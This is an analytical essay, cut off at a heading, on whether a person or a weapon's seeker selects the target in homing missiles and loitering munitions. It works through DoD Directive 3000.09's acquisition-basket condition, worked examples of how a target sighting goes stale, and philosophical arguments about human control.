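US policy can treat a missile fired at a radar the crew has located differently from an identical missile fired into a valley where the crew only expects to find one. The Department of Defense counts a lock-on-after-launch weapon as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on are ones an operator has selected.

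An operator can choose a particular target by controlling where and when the seeker searches, even if the seeker recognises only a kind of target. For example, a seeker may recognise tanks but be unable to tell one from another. If the operator picks a tank and the seeker searches a field where that is the only tank, the weapon will attack that tank or nothing.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how a fighter pilot chooses and attacks a target at long range. The pilot has no picture of the enemy aircraft and relies on radar data, its height and speed, signals that help tell friend from foe, and a general understanding of the situation. The pilot decides to attack that aircraft and fires. If the missile locks on after launch, it carries no data about that particular aircraft.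 It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. The pilot therefore has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view.

German submarine crews in the Second World War also found a ship and aimed at it before firing the Wren, a torpedo that was one of the first homing weapons. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to steer towards propeller noise. Scharre and Horowitz therefore regard the seeker as a way of correcting the crew's aim.

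The United States' September 2025 working paper for the GGE, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, relies on the operator's expectation that the missile will find the intended target. But an expectation can be sincere and still badly founded, as when an operator glances at an hour-old photograph of a lorry and expects the missile to find it. The directive's condition is stricter because it also requires crews to do what they can to make the expectation come true.

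However, the condition is loose, because procedures that maximize a probability can still leave it low, and the department sets no minimum. If the only report about a lorry is an hour old, the best available procedures may give the crew a one-in-ten chance of finding that lorry and no other. Any duty not to fire on such poor information would have to come from another rule, such as the directive's general demand for "appropriate care".

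The word "targets" causes a further difficulty because a tractor is not normally a target, so a basket that holds one selected tank and thirty tractors seems to satisfy the wording. But if the seeker sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank, the tractors matter as much as extra tanks would. The directive deals with attacks on unintended objects elsewhere, but for deciding who chose the object, it makes more sense to count everything in the basket that the seeker might accept.

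### How quickly a choice goes out of date

Suppose a reconnaissance crew sees an army lorry driving at 40 km/h, then loses sight of it. If nobody knows which way the lorry went, then after time t at speed v it could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt and area π(vt)² around the place where the crew last saw it. Suppose also that the countryside has one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres.

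| Time since the last sighting | Radius of the circle | Area | Civilian vehicles expected inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.11 km | 0.04 square km | 0.02 |
| 90 seconds | 1 km | about 3 square km | about 2 |
| 20 minutes | 13.3 km | about 560 square km | about 280 |

Twenty minutes is about 13 times as long as 90 seconds, but the area is about 180 times as large because it grows with the square of the time.

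After 90 seconds, the operator's information has narrowed the search to the lorry and a couple of other vehicles. If the target profile describes army lorries at all well, probably only one of them will match, and the seeker carries out a choice that the operator has already made. After 20 minutes, the same information leaves about 280 other vehicles. Even a good profile may fit several of them, and which one the weapon hits will depend on where the seeker searches first and how closely each vehicle matches the profile. The weapon then chooses the target, even though its seeker and software are the same as in the first case.

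A narrower search does not solve this. If the seeker still searches only the three square kilometres around the last sighting after 20 minutes, it covers about 0.6% of the circle where the lorry could be. If the lorry is equally likely to be anywhere in that circle, the weapon has less than a 1% chance of finding it. The search area will still contain about two civilian vehicles on average, so anything the seeker does find is very probably not the lorry.

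Real lorries mostly stay on roads, which narrows the search. A lorry that cannot leave one road is somewhere on a stretch of 2 km after 90 seconds and of nearly 27 km after 20 minutes, so the distance to search grows only in proportion to the time. But civilian vehicles stay on roads too, so there may be more of them per kilometre than the even spread assumed in the table suggests.

Even in the 90-second case, if civilian vehicles are scattered at random, there is about a four-in-five chance that the circle contains at least one. A seeker that accepted any vehicle would often select a civilian one, so a short flight still needs a profile that rejects most of the wrong objects.

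A launch order can fix a particular target only if the information behind it is still accurate when the weapon's seeker starts searching. That depends on the time since the target was last seen, not the time since launch. A flight time of only 90 seconds helps little if the report behind the attack was already 20 minutes old at launch. A drone may fly for an hour and still hit the right lorry if its pilot watches the lorry until the last ten seconds.

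### HARM and Harpy

The American AGM-88 high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) has a maximum range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. If the crew fires at a radar it has located, its choice of target has little time to go out of date, because a ground radar is unlikely to get far in that time and the missile cannot loiter to search for another.

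The crew still needs to know what else is nearby. If the chosen radar shuts down and a second one with the same signal starts up a few hundred metres away, the missile may turn towards the second. The crew would then have destroyed a radar it did not choose, despite following every procedure.

Scharre and Horowitz think it makes no sense to fire a HARM without a known radar as its target. If nothing is in view when the seeker switches on, the missile will probably run out of fuel, so the operator must know the particular target or "the munition is useless". This is usually true, but it only concerns whether a shot is worth taking. A crew could still fire into a valley because it expects enemy radars to switch on when aircraft approach. Most such shots would fail, but a successful one would destroy a radar that nobody had selected. The directive's condition would not cover such shots, because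 the operator selected no target for the basket to contain.

The Israeli Harpy also hunts radars, but its range of 500 km and top speed of 185 km/h mean it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives 2.5 hours, and Borsari gives nine, which may refer to a newer version. Even at 2.5 hours, the Harpy flies for more than thirty times as long as the HARM, so its operator can launch it without knowing of any particular radar.

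Under the Department of Defense's definition, an operator fairly clearly cannot call the radars in the search area a specific target group. The definition excludes a general class of targets and also a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". It presumably excludes a particular model of radar too, so the Harpy as operators normally use it is an autonomous weapon.

In the Brookings article, Kelsey Atherton compares loitering munitions to airborne mines, since both are explosives that respond to whatever their sensors pick up. The comparison works well for timing, because neither the person who lays a mine nor the Harpy's operator knows when something will set the weapon off. It works less well for location because, as Scharre and Horowitz note, people generally know where a mine is, even if they do not know who or what will trigger it.

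Some sea mines are closer to the Harpy. When a ship passes, an encapsulated torpedo mine releases a torpedo that homes in on it. Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that Russia and China had one such mine, the PMK-2, in service. They classed the Wren as a weapon whose target a person selects, and the PMK-2 as closer to a loitering munition. Both involve a homing torpedo, but a submarine crew had found a ship before launching the Wren, whereas nobody has picked out the ship that triggers a PMK-2.

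An operator could also use a Harpy the way crews normally use a HARM. Suppose a reconnaissance drone is watching the only radar in a small valley, and the operator restricts the Harpy's search to that valley for ten minutes. The operator has then chosen that radar, and the Harpy only has to find it. The Harpy would still be an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it can select targets by itself.

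### When the target changes during the flight

Just Security describes a harder case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation was a specific target group when the brigade launched the drones. It is less clear whether the drones should now hunt for the tanks one by one.

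The group could be understood as the tanks themselves, in which case it still exists wherever they have gone, or as the formation the brigade selected, which no longer exists. The drones' sensors cannot resolve this, because software that recognises tanks can rarely distinguish between a tank from the original group and one that was already hiding in the woods.

The acquisition-basket condition depends on which other tanks are in the area. If the tanks can drive at 40 km/h, they could spread over as much as 560 square km in the 20 minutes between the sighting and the launch, and farther during the flight. If there are no other tanks in that area, the drones can hit only tanks that the brigade selected, however widely they have scattered, but if a second company is hiding there, the drones may hit tanks that nobody selected. The brigade may not know which is true, and its order was the same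 in both cases.

Noah Tan writes in his article that a search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement. He adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original targets would be responsible if the drones then violated the laws of war.

The directive partly answers this by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that fit the operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A drone without a working link can only stop, and for that its developers must have programmed it to check for some sign that the plan has failed, such as finding one tank where there should be ten.

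The attack may still count as semi-autonomous if the drones hit tanks from the second company, because the condition concerns the procedures that crews rely on, and a brigade that did everything it could may have met it. The classification can therefore be correct even though no person chose the tank that a drone hit. This differs from an arrow that misses and hits someone else, because the software matched the second company's tank and steered the drone towards it.

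#### A drone that loses its mark

A pilot marks an army lorry on the screen, the radio link fails, and the lorry disappears behind some houses. The drone then finds a similar lorry and attacks it. The directive's condition applies when the seeker activates, but this drone's camera has been on since take-off, so the condition, read literally, may not cover the second search. It makes more sense to apply the condition again each time the software looks for a target it has lost.

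The earlier figures suggest roughly how long such a search can last before it becomes a new choice. Ten seconds after the lorry goes out of sight, it is within about 110 metres of where it disappeared, and the chance that a civilian vehicle is in that circle is about one in fifty. After two minutes, the circle contains nearly three other vehicles on average. A developer could make the drone stop searching after a set time, but keeping the expected number of other vehicles below 0.1 would require a limit of about 23 seconds, and a much shorter one on a busy street. Even a short limit would not help if two similar lorries went under the same bridge and only one came out.

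The pilot's knowledge also matters. A pilot who launches the drone knowing that it will look for any similar lorry has at least authorised an attack on that kind of target, but not if they think it will only follow the marked lorry. The Department of Defense requires controls that clearly indicate which actions the system will perform, and a drone that switches to a wider search without the pilot's knowledge seems not to meet this requirement.

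### Is the difference one of degree?

The short flight differs from the long one by degree, with no exact second dividing them. Singling out the target takes one or two yes-or-no answers when there are two or three candidates, and about eight when there are 280. Some of these answers come from the operator's information and the rest from the seeker, and the seeker's share grows steadily as the information ages.

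Scharre and Horowitz accept that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. They write that the main technical differences are flight time and the area the weapon can cover. But they argue that these differences change what the operator has to know, and therefore what kind of decision the operator makes. A short-range missile is wasted unless the operator has a particular target for it, whereas a loitering munition can be useful without one.

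In 2015, a weapon's short flight time was strong evidence that somebody had chosen its target. The Harpy was then the only operational loitering munition found to select its own targets. Missiles flew for minutes, the Harpy flew for hours, and few weapons fell in between. The argument is weaker for cheap drones with intermediate flight times. The smaller Switchblade, for example, can fly for about 15 minutes according to Brookings, although it sends video to its operator. Ukraine can launch its Hornet drones by the hundred towards an approximate area. An army that can accept losing most of them does not need to know of a particular target for each one, so a drone's short flight time is no longer good evidence that somebody chose its target.

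It is also less clear whether a person chose the target when the target is a group. The sensor fuzed weapon, an American bomb, releases smaller munitions, each with its own seeker, over a group of tanks. Scharre and Horowitz count it as a weapon whose targets a person selects, because its flight is so short that the crew must already know which group it is attacking. But the crew does not decide which tank each munition hits. Most people would probably accept that for ten tanks in a field, but it becomes harder to accept as the group gets larger and looser, and Just Security points out that the Pentagon has not said how tightly bounded a group has to be.

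An operator who leaves a seeker two possible targets has still decided far more than one who leaves it 280. Governments often set limits on a continuous scale, as they do for drivers' blood alcohol, and could do so here for the age of the last sighting or the number of other objects the seeker is likely to find. Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary and would need to differ between an empty desert and a city.

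### Classifying the use or the machine

The acquisition-basket condition depends on procedures, so the same weapon can meet it in one army and fail it in another. The United States (2020) defended this approach at the GGE. It asked whether people are worried about a type of weapon or about how someone uses it, and gave the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks. In a later submission to the United Nations, it said that its definitions concern what people use a machine for, and that technical criteria could soon be obsolete.

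This seems right if we want to know who chose the target in a particular attack. In the lorry example, the same seeker carried out the operator's choice after 90 seconds but selected the target itself after 20 minutes. An engineer could not tell which had happened by taking the seeker apart.

Scharre and Horowitz agree, and apply the idea more consistently than the directive does. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself. Their definition instead depends on whether the weapon is "intended" to engage targets that no human has decided on. By that definition, a HARM that crews only ever fire at located radars is semi-autonomous, even if its seeker could do more. They also suggest the terms "self-targeted" and "human-targeted", which avoid the word "autonomous".

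Critics of Scharre and Horowitz argue that a homing missile selects its target because its seeker finds one. Scharre and Horowitz cite Rebecca Crootof's article *The Killer Robots Are Here* and a 2014 reply to them by Mark Gubrud. They answer that if the critics were right, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing".

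A critic could accept that homing weapons are old without accepting that people chose everything those weapons hit. Militaries may have been leaving some choices to seekers since the Wren, and people may not have objected much because the choices were small. The reply works better as an argument about treaties, because governments that want to restrict a new kind of weapon will struggle to agree on a definition that also covers most of the missiles they already own.

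A more practical objection is that outsiders can rarely check how an army uses its weapons. According to Just Security, some weapons that could operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An army can change its doctrine without altering the weapon or announcing the change. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The latest public version dates from 2018.

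A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If the meaning of "select" depends on how a weapon is used, this could be true even of a weapon whose software can do both autonomously. A change in procedure could also make it false, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

Internal Department of Defense rules require officials to document that a weapon's intended use exempts it from senior review. The heads of US military commands may not use the weapon outside that exemption without specific approval. These rules should make it harder for an American unit to turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one on its own initiative, but they do little to help a foreign government know what the weapon will do.

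The classification also matters less in the United States than people often assume. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that there is no requirement for a human in the loop, although officials and experts often cite one. The main benefit to a developer of successfully presenting a weapon as semi-autonomous is avoiding the senior review.

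A classification that depends on how a weapon is used suits some purposes better than others. A government deciding which weapons to review before anyone has used them should probably look at what the weapons can do, since procedures can change later. Someone investigating a particular strike needs to know when a person last saw the target, where the seeker could search and what else was there. The code recovered in Zaporizhzhia listed the classes of object that the drone could attack, but investigators could not learn from it what the operators knew about the petrol station when they launched the drone.

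## The argument that a sensor extends the operator's judgement

A ship's gunner who fires at a dot on a radar screen has decided to attack an aircraft without seeing it, and nobody would say that the radar made the decision. People who defend weapons like the Harpy argue that a seeker is one more instrument of this sort, even though it does its work after the launch. No single source sets out the whole argument, but American government papers, two former Pentagon officials and a few philosophers each supply part of it:

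1. People already decide to attack through instruments, such as gunsights, radar and sonar, that detect things they cannot see for themselves.
2. A seeker applies criteria that people wrote, and has no purposes of its own.
3. The operator chooses the weapon, the place, the time and the criteria, knowing how the weapon performs.
4. A person can decide in advance about a case that will come up later and out of sight.
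5. The attack therefore carries out the operator's decision, and the lack of a last look does not change whose decision it is.

If the argument works, the operator who launched a Harpy into the hills decided to destroy whichever radar it found.

### Who makes the argument

In a 2017 working paper for the GGE, the United States argued that the laws of war impose duties on people, not weapons. It said a weapon doesn't have to determine whether its target is a military objective, but people have to use it in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians. It also said a weapon's ability to assess targets helps people apply the law rather than replacing their judgement. As a precedent, it cited homing missiles, which it called "relatively rudimentary autonomous weapons", although by 2025 it wanted the GGE's definition to exclude them.

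The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), another GGE working paper, describes three ways of using a weapon's autonomous functions:

- An operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile at it. The missile compares the emissions it picks up with a stored library and steers itself to that system.
- A sensor gives the operator information. A counter-battery radar, for example, works out where incoming shells came from so that artillery crews can fire back.
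- A commander activates a weapon against targets that nobody knows of yet. Examples are a system that shoots down rockets approaching a vehicle, and a field of anti-tank mines at a mountain pass.

The United States argued that the missile raises no new legal issues, because the operator uses it just as they would a missile without automatic guidance. For the mines and the rocket defences, it accepted that the operator "would not expressly intend to strike a specific target". It thought attacks with these weapons could still be lawful if the operator intends to attack military objectives and the weapon selects them reliably enough.

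Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, applies similar reasoning to the whole kill chain in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He thinks that only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, but that a weapon may then finish the sequence alone. He considers human judgement sufficient as long as the sequence is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

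Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, asks readers to imagine an air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision and that nobody can overrule after launch. As with today's radar-guided AIM-120, a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile. The only difference Horowitz sees is the new missile's smarter seeker.

The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that what people call an autonomous weapon's decisions are really the decisions of its makers. He was partly answering Sparrow, who asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) whom we should hold responsible when such a weapon is involved in an atrocity, and who worried about a "responsibility gap". In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), a Uehiro Centre blog post based on his paper, Robillard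 writes that either there are "no killer robots, just us", or these machines are a new kind of moral being, which would make far greater moral demands on us.

Robillard's claim does not quite support the same conclusion as Horowitz's. A weapon's makers are mostly engineers, who may never have heard of the attack. If the choice of a radar in the hills was the engineers' decision, it was not the operator's. The argument therefore works only if the operator adopts the engineers' criteria, by choosing to use them and knowing what they are.

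### Extending a person's will

The philosopher Nathan Wood gives the fullest version of the argument in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems: extensions or replacements of human will and control?*, which appeared online in November 2025. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper in its survey of military AI, but Wood is the lead author of both, so the citation is not independent support.

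Wood (2026) distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A machine extends a person's will if the person understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to set suitable limits. People offload their will when they defer to a machine's advice, as analysts may do with software that recommends targets. On this account, someone who launches a weapon that nobody can stop may exercise more judgement than someone who approves every strike a computer suggests.

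Wood's main example is a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. He argues that each vehicle the weapon attacks is a target because the combatant willed it. Suppose the weapon sometimes confuses bulldozers with tanks, and the combatant knows this and attacks at night, when few bulldozers are about. Wood says the weapon is still under human control if it hits a bulldozer. He compares the combatant to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there may be civilians inside.

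The word "every" does a lot of work in this example. In the notation used earlier for the three radars, with T(x) now meaning "x is a target of the chosen type in the chosen area", the intentions are:

- for grid square D-14, I ∀x (T(x) → D(x)), or "destroy every target of this type";
- for the Harpy in the hills, I ∃x (T(x) ∧ D(x)), or "destroy some target of this type".

The order for D-14 covers every vehicle of the right type, so no choice among them remains. The Harpy is a single munition that can destroy only one of the three radars, and its order does not specify which. Wood's argument is therefore stronger for a swarm that can attack everything in an area than for a single munition. Even in D-14, though, the weapon has to determine whether an object such as a bulldozer is an armoured vehicle, which the combatant's order cannot settle.

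Wood also considers someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. He says this person controls the gun, though not exactly where the bullets land, and is using that control negligently. That is a reasonable use of the word "control", but it separates controlling a weapon from choosing what it hits. Wood himself writes that autonomous weapons "will still be making ultimate target selections and engagements on their own", though he explains that he uses such language only as shorthand for processes that machines execute.

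### A gunsight or a standing order

A rifle scope gives a soldier a better view, and the soldier then decides whether to fire. The counter-battery radar in the American paper also helps a person make a decision. The Harpy's seeker operates only after the operator has finished deciding, and its output goes straight to the steering without being shown to the operator.

Horowitz's comparison with the AIM-120 is better than one with a scope, because the AIM-120's seeker also works after launch. But a pilot who fires an AIM-120 has normally picked out an aircraft first. Horowitz says that his imaginary missile will "look for a target", without saying whether the operator has a particular aircraft in mind. If the operator does, the comparison holds. If the operator only expects to find enemy aircraft somewhere ahead, the imaginary missile is doing something that the AIM-120 normally doesn't.

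A standing order may be a closer comparison. An officer tells a sentry to shoot anyone who climbs the fence at night, then goes to bed. If the sentry shoots an intruder, the officer is responsible for the order, but the sentry also made a decision. The sentry could have held fire on seeing that the intruder was a child, so the officer was relying on the sentry's judgement as well as on the rule.

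A defender can reply that a seeker isn't a person, so the decision must belong to whoever gave the order. Robillard's choice between a new moral being and "just us" works in much the same way. But this assumes that somebody must have decided on the particular target, and an operator's responsibility for an attack does not show that the operator chose the target. A driver who parks on a steep hill and forgets the handbrake is to blame if the car rolls down and hits another, even though nobody decided which car it would hit.

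The seeker can also be described without treating it as a person. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee, Professor Christian Enemark describes AI as a technology for "substituting human control of a specific function" with control by a machine. He means narrow machine functions, not human-level intelligence. In these terms, the weapon has taken over the sentry's job of recognising an intruder, although it does not decide anything in the way a sentry does.

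### Does a conditional decision settle the case?

An operator who tells a munition to strike anything that emits a certain signal might have decided to strike, even if they don't know what the munition has detected when it does. Similarly, an investor might tell a broker's computer to sell some shares if the price drops below £50. If the computer sells them a week later, the investor decided to sell, even if they didn't know the price at the time.

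The investor's instruction works well because the investor cares about the price, and the computer can read it directly. A weapon's operator wants to destroy enemy air defences, and a radio signal is only evidence that they are there. If the enemy puts a decoy transmitter next to a school, the operator's instruction still covers the decoy, even though attacking it would not serve the operator's purpose.

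Wood discusses a similar gap with a smart thermostat that someone sets up to keep the office comfortable for themselves. One day they wear a thick sweater and the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood says the owner controlled the thermostat all along and simply forgot about the colleague.

Wood uses the example of the cold room against the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They argue that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons, and they doubt that autonomous weapons can do this. Wood answers that no law requires weapons to respond to reasons, and that people can consider the reasons beforehand. This is a good reply on the law and on who is to blame for the cold room. But it would be odd to say that the owner decided to make the colleague ill, because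 the owner only decided on a temperature and overlooked something.

People sometimes decide in advance about situations they will not be able to judge at the time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons. The name recalls the advance directives in which patients say what treatment they would refuse if they became unable to speak. However, a doctor reading a directive at the bedside can consider whether the situation is one the patient had in mind, while nobody can make that check for a munition without a link to its operator.

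One way to test whether a conditional decision settles a particular case is to imagine that the operator could see what the seeker had found. If the operator would have nothing left to decide, the earlier instruction was enough. That would probably be true of a lone enemy radar on an empty hillside, unless it mattered to the operator which radar the munition destroyed. If the radar were beside a clinic, the operator would have to decide whether the attack was worth the risk to the patients. An operator who didn't know about the clinic could not have considered that risk before launch, so nobody made that decision.

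### Landmines

If deciding on the condition for an attack makes the attack a human decision, then a landmine's explosion is a human decision too. A soldier who buries an anti-tank mine has decided, in effect, that it should explode when something heavy drives over it. People designed the fuse, and the soldier chose where to put the mine and knows how it works.

Defenders of the argument also compare these weapons to mines. The United States pointed out in 2019 that armies may lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to destroy any specific tank, and argued that the same can be true of weapons that select their own targets. Wood argues that control need not be direct, because otherwise planting anti-tank mines would be inherently wrong, and he thinks it clearly isn't.

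Suppose, though, that the fighting moves elsewhere and a bus drives over the mine three years later. We might well blame the soldier, or the army that never cleared the minefield, but we wouldn't say that the soldier had decided to blow up a bus, because his decision was about a battle that ended long ago and the mine responded only to weight. A Harpy does much better on both counts because it flies for hours rather than years and searches for a fairly distinctive signal. The United States also recommends precautions such as warnings, monitoring and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself, so that a mine might shut off after two days, long before the bus arrives.

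The comparison therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that a decision made in advance fits the eventual attack less well as time passes and the criteria get cruder. Even if the argument is correct, it may not settle whether a weapon should be allowed. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and they did not have to deny that people decide to lay them. Wood similarly says that his conclusion about control is not necessarily an argument for autonomous weapons.

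#### What the American sources concede

The American sources also claim less than the argument's conclusion might suggest. Work says that people choose a semi-autonomous weapon's target before they activate it, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its own target afterwards. He also writes that American forces long ago gave weapons their "proxy" for the last steps of an attack. A shareholder who gives someone a proxy accepts the resulting vote, but the proxy holder may still choose how to cast it.

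The United States told the UN in 2024 that people's ability to rely on these weapons to select and engage targets makes them "fundamentally different from other weapons". In the same submission, it said the key issue was to ensure that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. These statements are compatible, because a weapon can do what its operator generally intended and still select the particular target itself. Someone who thinks the Harpy chose the radar could agree with both.

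Work, Horowitz and the US government mainly defend the idea that people exercise judgement over the use of force and answer for the results. *LAWS Need Laws* (2025), a law-school article, observes that the "human judgment" US policy requires seems to concern when and where to use a weapon, but "not against whom".

In one of Horowitz's harder examples, a commander authorises an uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers during a mission, and the aircraft launches missiles by itself when it identifies them. Horowitz says that the commander would be accountable for this use of force, which seems fair. But authorising a mission does not amount to deciding on every target. A general who orders an offensive is responsible for it without having decided on every lorry that anyone destroys in it.

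### Criteria that nobody wrote

When a weapon looks for a stored radar signal, an engineer can print out the signal and say what will match it. Some work describes older systems that compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it. For software that learns from pictures, engineers instead supply labelled images, and a training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software mostly gives the right labels. Nobody writes down how to recognise an army lorry, and engineers often cannot work out from the numbers how the software does it.

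People still choose the labels, but a label like "military truck" does not specify how to recognise one. If most of the military trucks in the training pictures stood on muddy tracks, the software might partly be recognising mud. So a seeker trained this way does not literally apply criteria that people wrote.

The United States gave the GGE an answer to this in 2017 and repeated it to the UN in 2024. It said that the type of algorithm matters no more legally than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, because the law governs how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. The comparison is not very convincing, since a rocket's fuel normally has no effect on what the rocket flies towards. But the point about expectations has some force. Armies use dogs to find explosives without knowing exactly what the dogs smell, and officers order soldiers to fire at tanks without defining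 "tank" for them.

The premise could therefore be that a seeker applies criteria that people trained and tested. That would be enough for the argument, but the argument would then depend more on what the operator knows about the weapon's performance. An operator who knows the stored signal can work out what else might emit it. With learned recognition, the operator has to rely on test results and on the attack taking place in conditions similar to those of the tests.

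An operator may learn little about a missile's reliability from a published figure, as with the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile. In an emergency, its software can lock on to fixed targets without an operator, after training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and question whether that is enough for a missile that is likely to kill people. Their calculation is weak evidence that the training was inadequate, because successive frames of a film are nearly identical and, as they accept, the developers probably selected the images with care. But the number of frames doesn't show that the missile is reliable either. An operator would need to know how often it picks the wrong object in places like the one where they mean to use it.

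Wood does not extend his argument to weapons that go on learning after launch. He assumes that people have ultimate control over the programs their weapons run, and an operator cannot adopt criteria that the weapon will change during the flight.

### What the operator has to know

The argument only works for operators who know how their weapon performs. Work says that anyone who uses such a weapon needs enough information about its expected performance, the intended target, the surroundings and any civilians in the area. The United States similarly said in its 2017 paper that rigorous testing gives commanders a reasonable expectation of a weapon's likely effects. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the legal principle of distinguishing civilians from military targets mainly regulates how people use weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. The operator's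 knowledge therefore has to be established for each attack and can't be assumed.

The CAPTOR mine, included in Work's history of American weapons, met the condition fairly easily. The US Navy introduced it in 1979 and designed it to sit anchored in deep water. It ignored surface ships, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. There were no civilian objects at those depths, and friendly submarine crews would know where the mines were and keep away. So an officer who ordered the laying of a CAPTOR minefield could be fairly confident about what it would attack, even without knowing which submarine would come.

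The Pentagon never put the LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon, into service, although it passed its tests. Its developers designed it to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack the wrong objects, especially in longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Work presents this as evidence of American caution. It is also evidence that people may not trust a weapon enough to treat its selections as their own, even when it does well in tests.

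Some critics accept part of this reasoning. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in certain restricted domains than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that something about it is ethically wrong.

Operators of cheap drones are often in a worse position than a navy laying mines in deep water. The drones search areas with farms, roads and petrol stations, and a crew may know little about the training images. An operator who does not know that a drone will look for similar lorries after losing a marked one has not adopted the criteria for that search.

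### Artillery fire at a map position

Artillery crews have long fired at places they cannot see. A scout reports an army lorry at a crossroads, the crew finds the crossroads on a map and fires, and nobody is watching when the shells land. By then the lorry may have left and a farmer may have arrived. We still say that people decided to shell the crossroads, so a decision to attack does not always require a final check of the target. Horowitz similarly says that talk of humans "in the loop" implies a level of supervision that even conventional weapons lack.

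Work also argues that checking every attack by the sensor fuzed weapon would take 40 operators, because it releases 40 small munitions that attack within seconds. He warns that a general requirement for live supervision might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. This is a serious objection to the requirement, but it doesn't settle who chose each vehicle. Even if a check is impractical, it may be the only point at which a person could have made that choice.

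Artillery also differs from a self-targeting weapon in what the person decides. The crew chooses a place, and apart from errors in aim, the shells land there, whatever is there. The drone's operator chooses a kind of object and an area, and the drone flies to whatever seems to match. If the lorry has left, the shells hit an empty road, while the drone may keep searching and hit a tractor. The artillery crew can check the map for a clinic near the crossroads, but the drone's operator would have to check the whole search area.

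This can make either weapon more dangerous to civilians. Suppose the lorry has gone and one tractor is somewhere in the surrounding square kilometre. A shell that is deadly within 50 metres covers about 0.8% of that area, so if it lands there at random, it has about that chance of hitting the tractor.

| Weapon | Chance of hitting the tractor |
|---|---|
| One shell | about 0.8% |
| Twenty shells, landing at random | about 15% |
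| A drone that mistakes one tractor in 10 for an army lorry | 10% |
| A drone that mistakes one tractor in 200 for an army lorry | 0.5% |

The figures for the drone assume that it searches the whole square and finds the tractor. Real shells would also fall closer together, around the crew's aiming point. Even so, the example shows why the United States could suggest in 2019 that a weapon that targets enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminate than artillery fire meant to block their way. It also suggested that using such a weapon might count as an extra precaution. With these numbers, the first suggestion holds for the drone that makes one mistake in 200, but the drone that makes one in 10 is more dangerous to the farmer than a single shell.

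## The argument that the weapon makes the choice

A drone that rarely mistakes a tractor for an army lorry may be safer for farmers than a shell. It may also destroy a lorry that nobody had decided to attack, and critics of autonomous weapons think this matters in itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A decision to use force concerns a particular person or object, in its circumstances at the time.
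2. The operator of a weapon that searches for its target does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.
3. A match between what the sensor picks up and the target profile settles these things.
4. Nobody reviews the match before impact.
5. Therefore, no human decided on that attack.

A position paper by the ICRC (2021) comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. It describes autonomous weapons as ones that "fire themselves when triggered by an object or person" and distinguishes them from other weapons by whether a person chooses the specific target. The ICRC (2026) has since repeated that the user cannot determine in advance who or what such a weapon will strike.

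If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because nobody can have decided anything about an object they never considered. But the conclusion is only that no person chose the target. To say that the weapon chose it is a further claim, which some critics avoid making.

### Does a decision have to concern a particular object?

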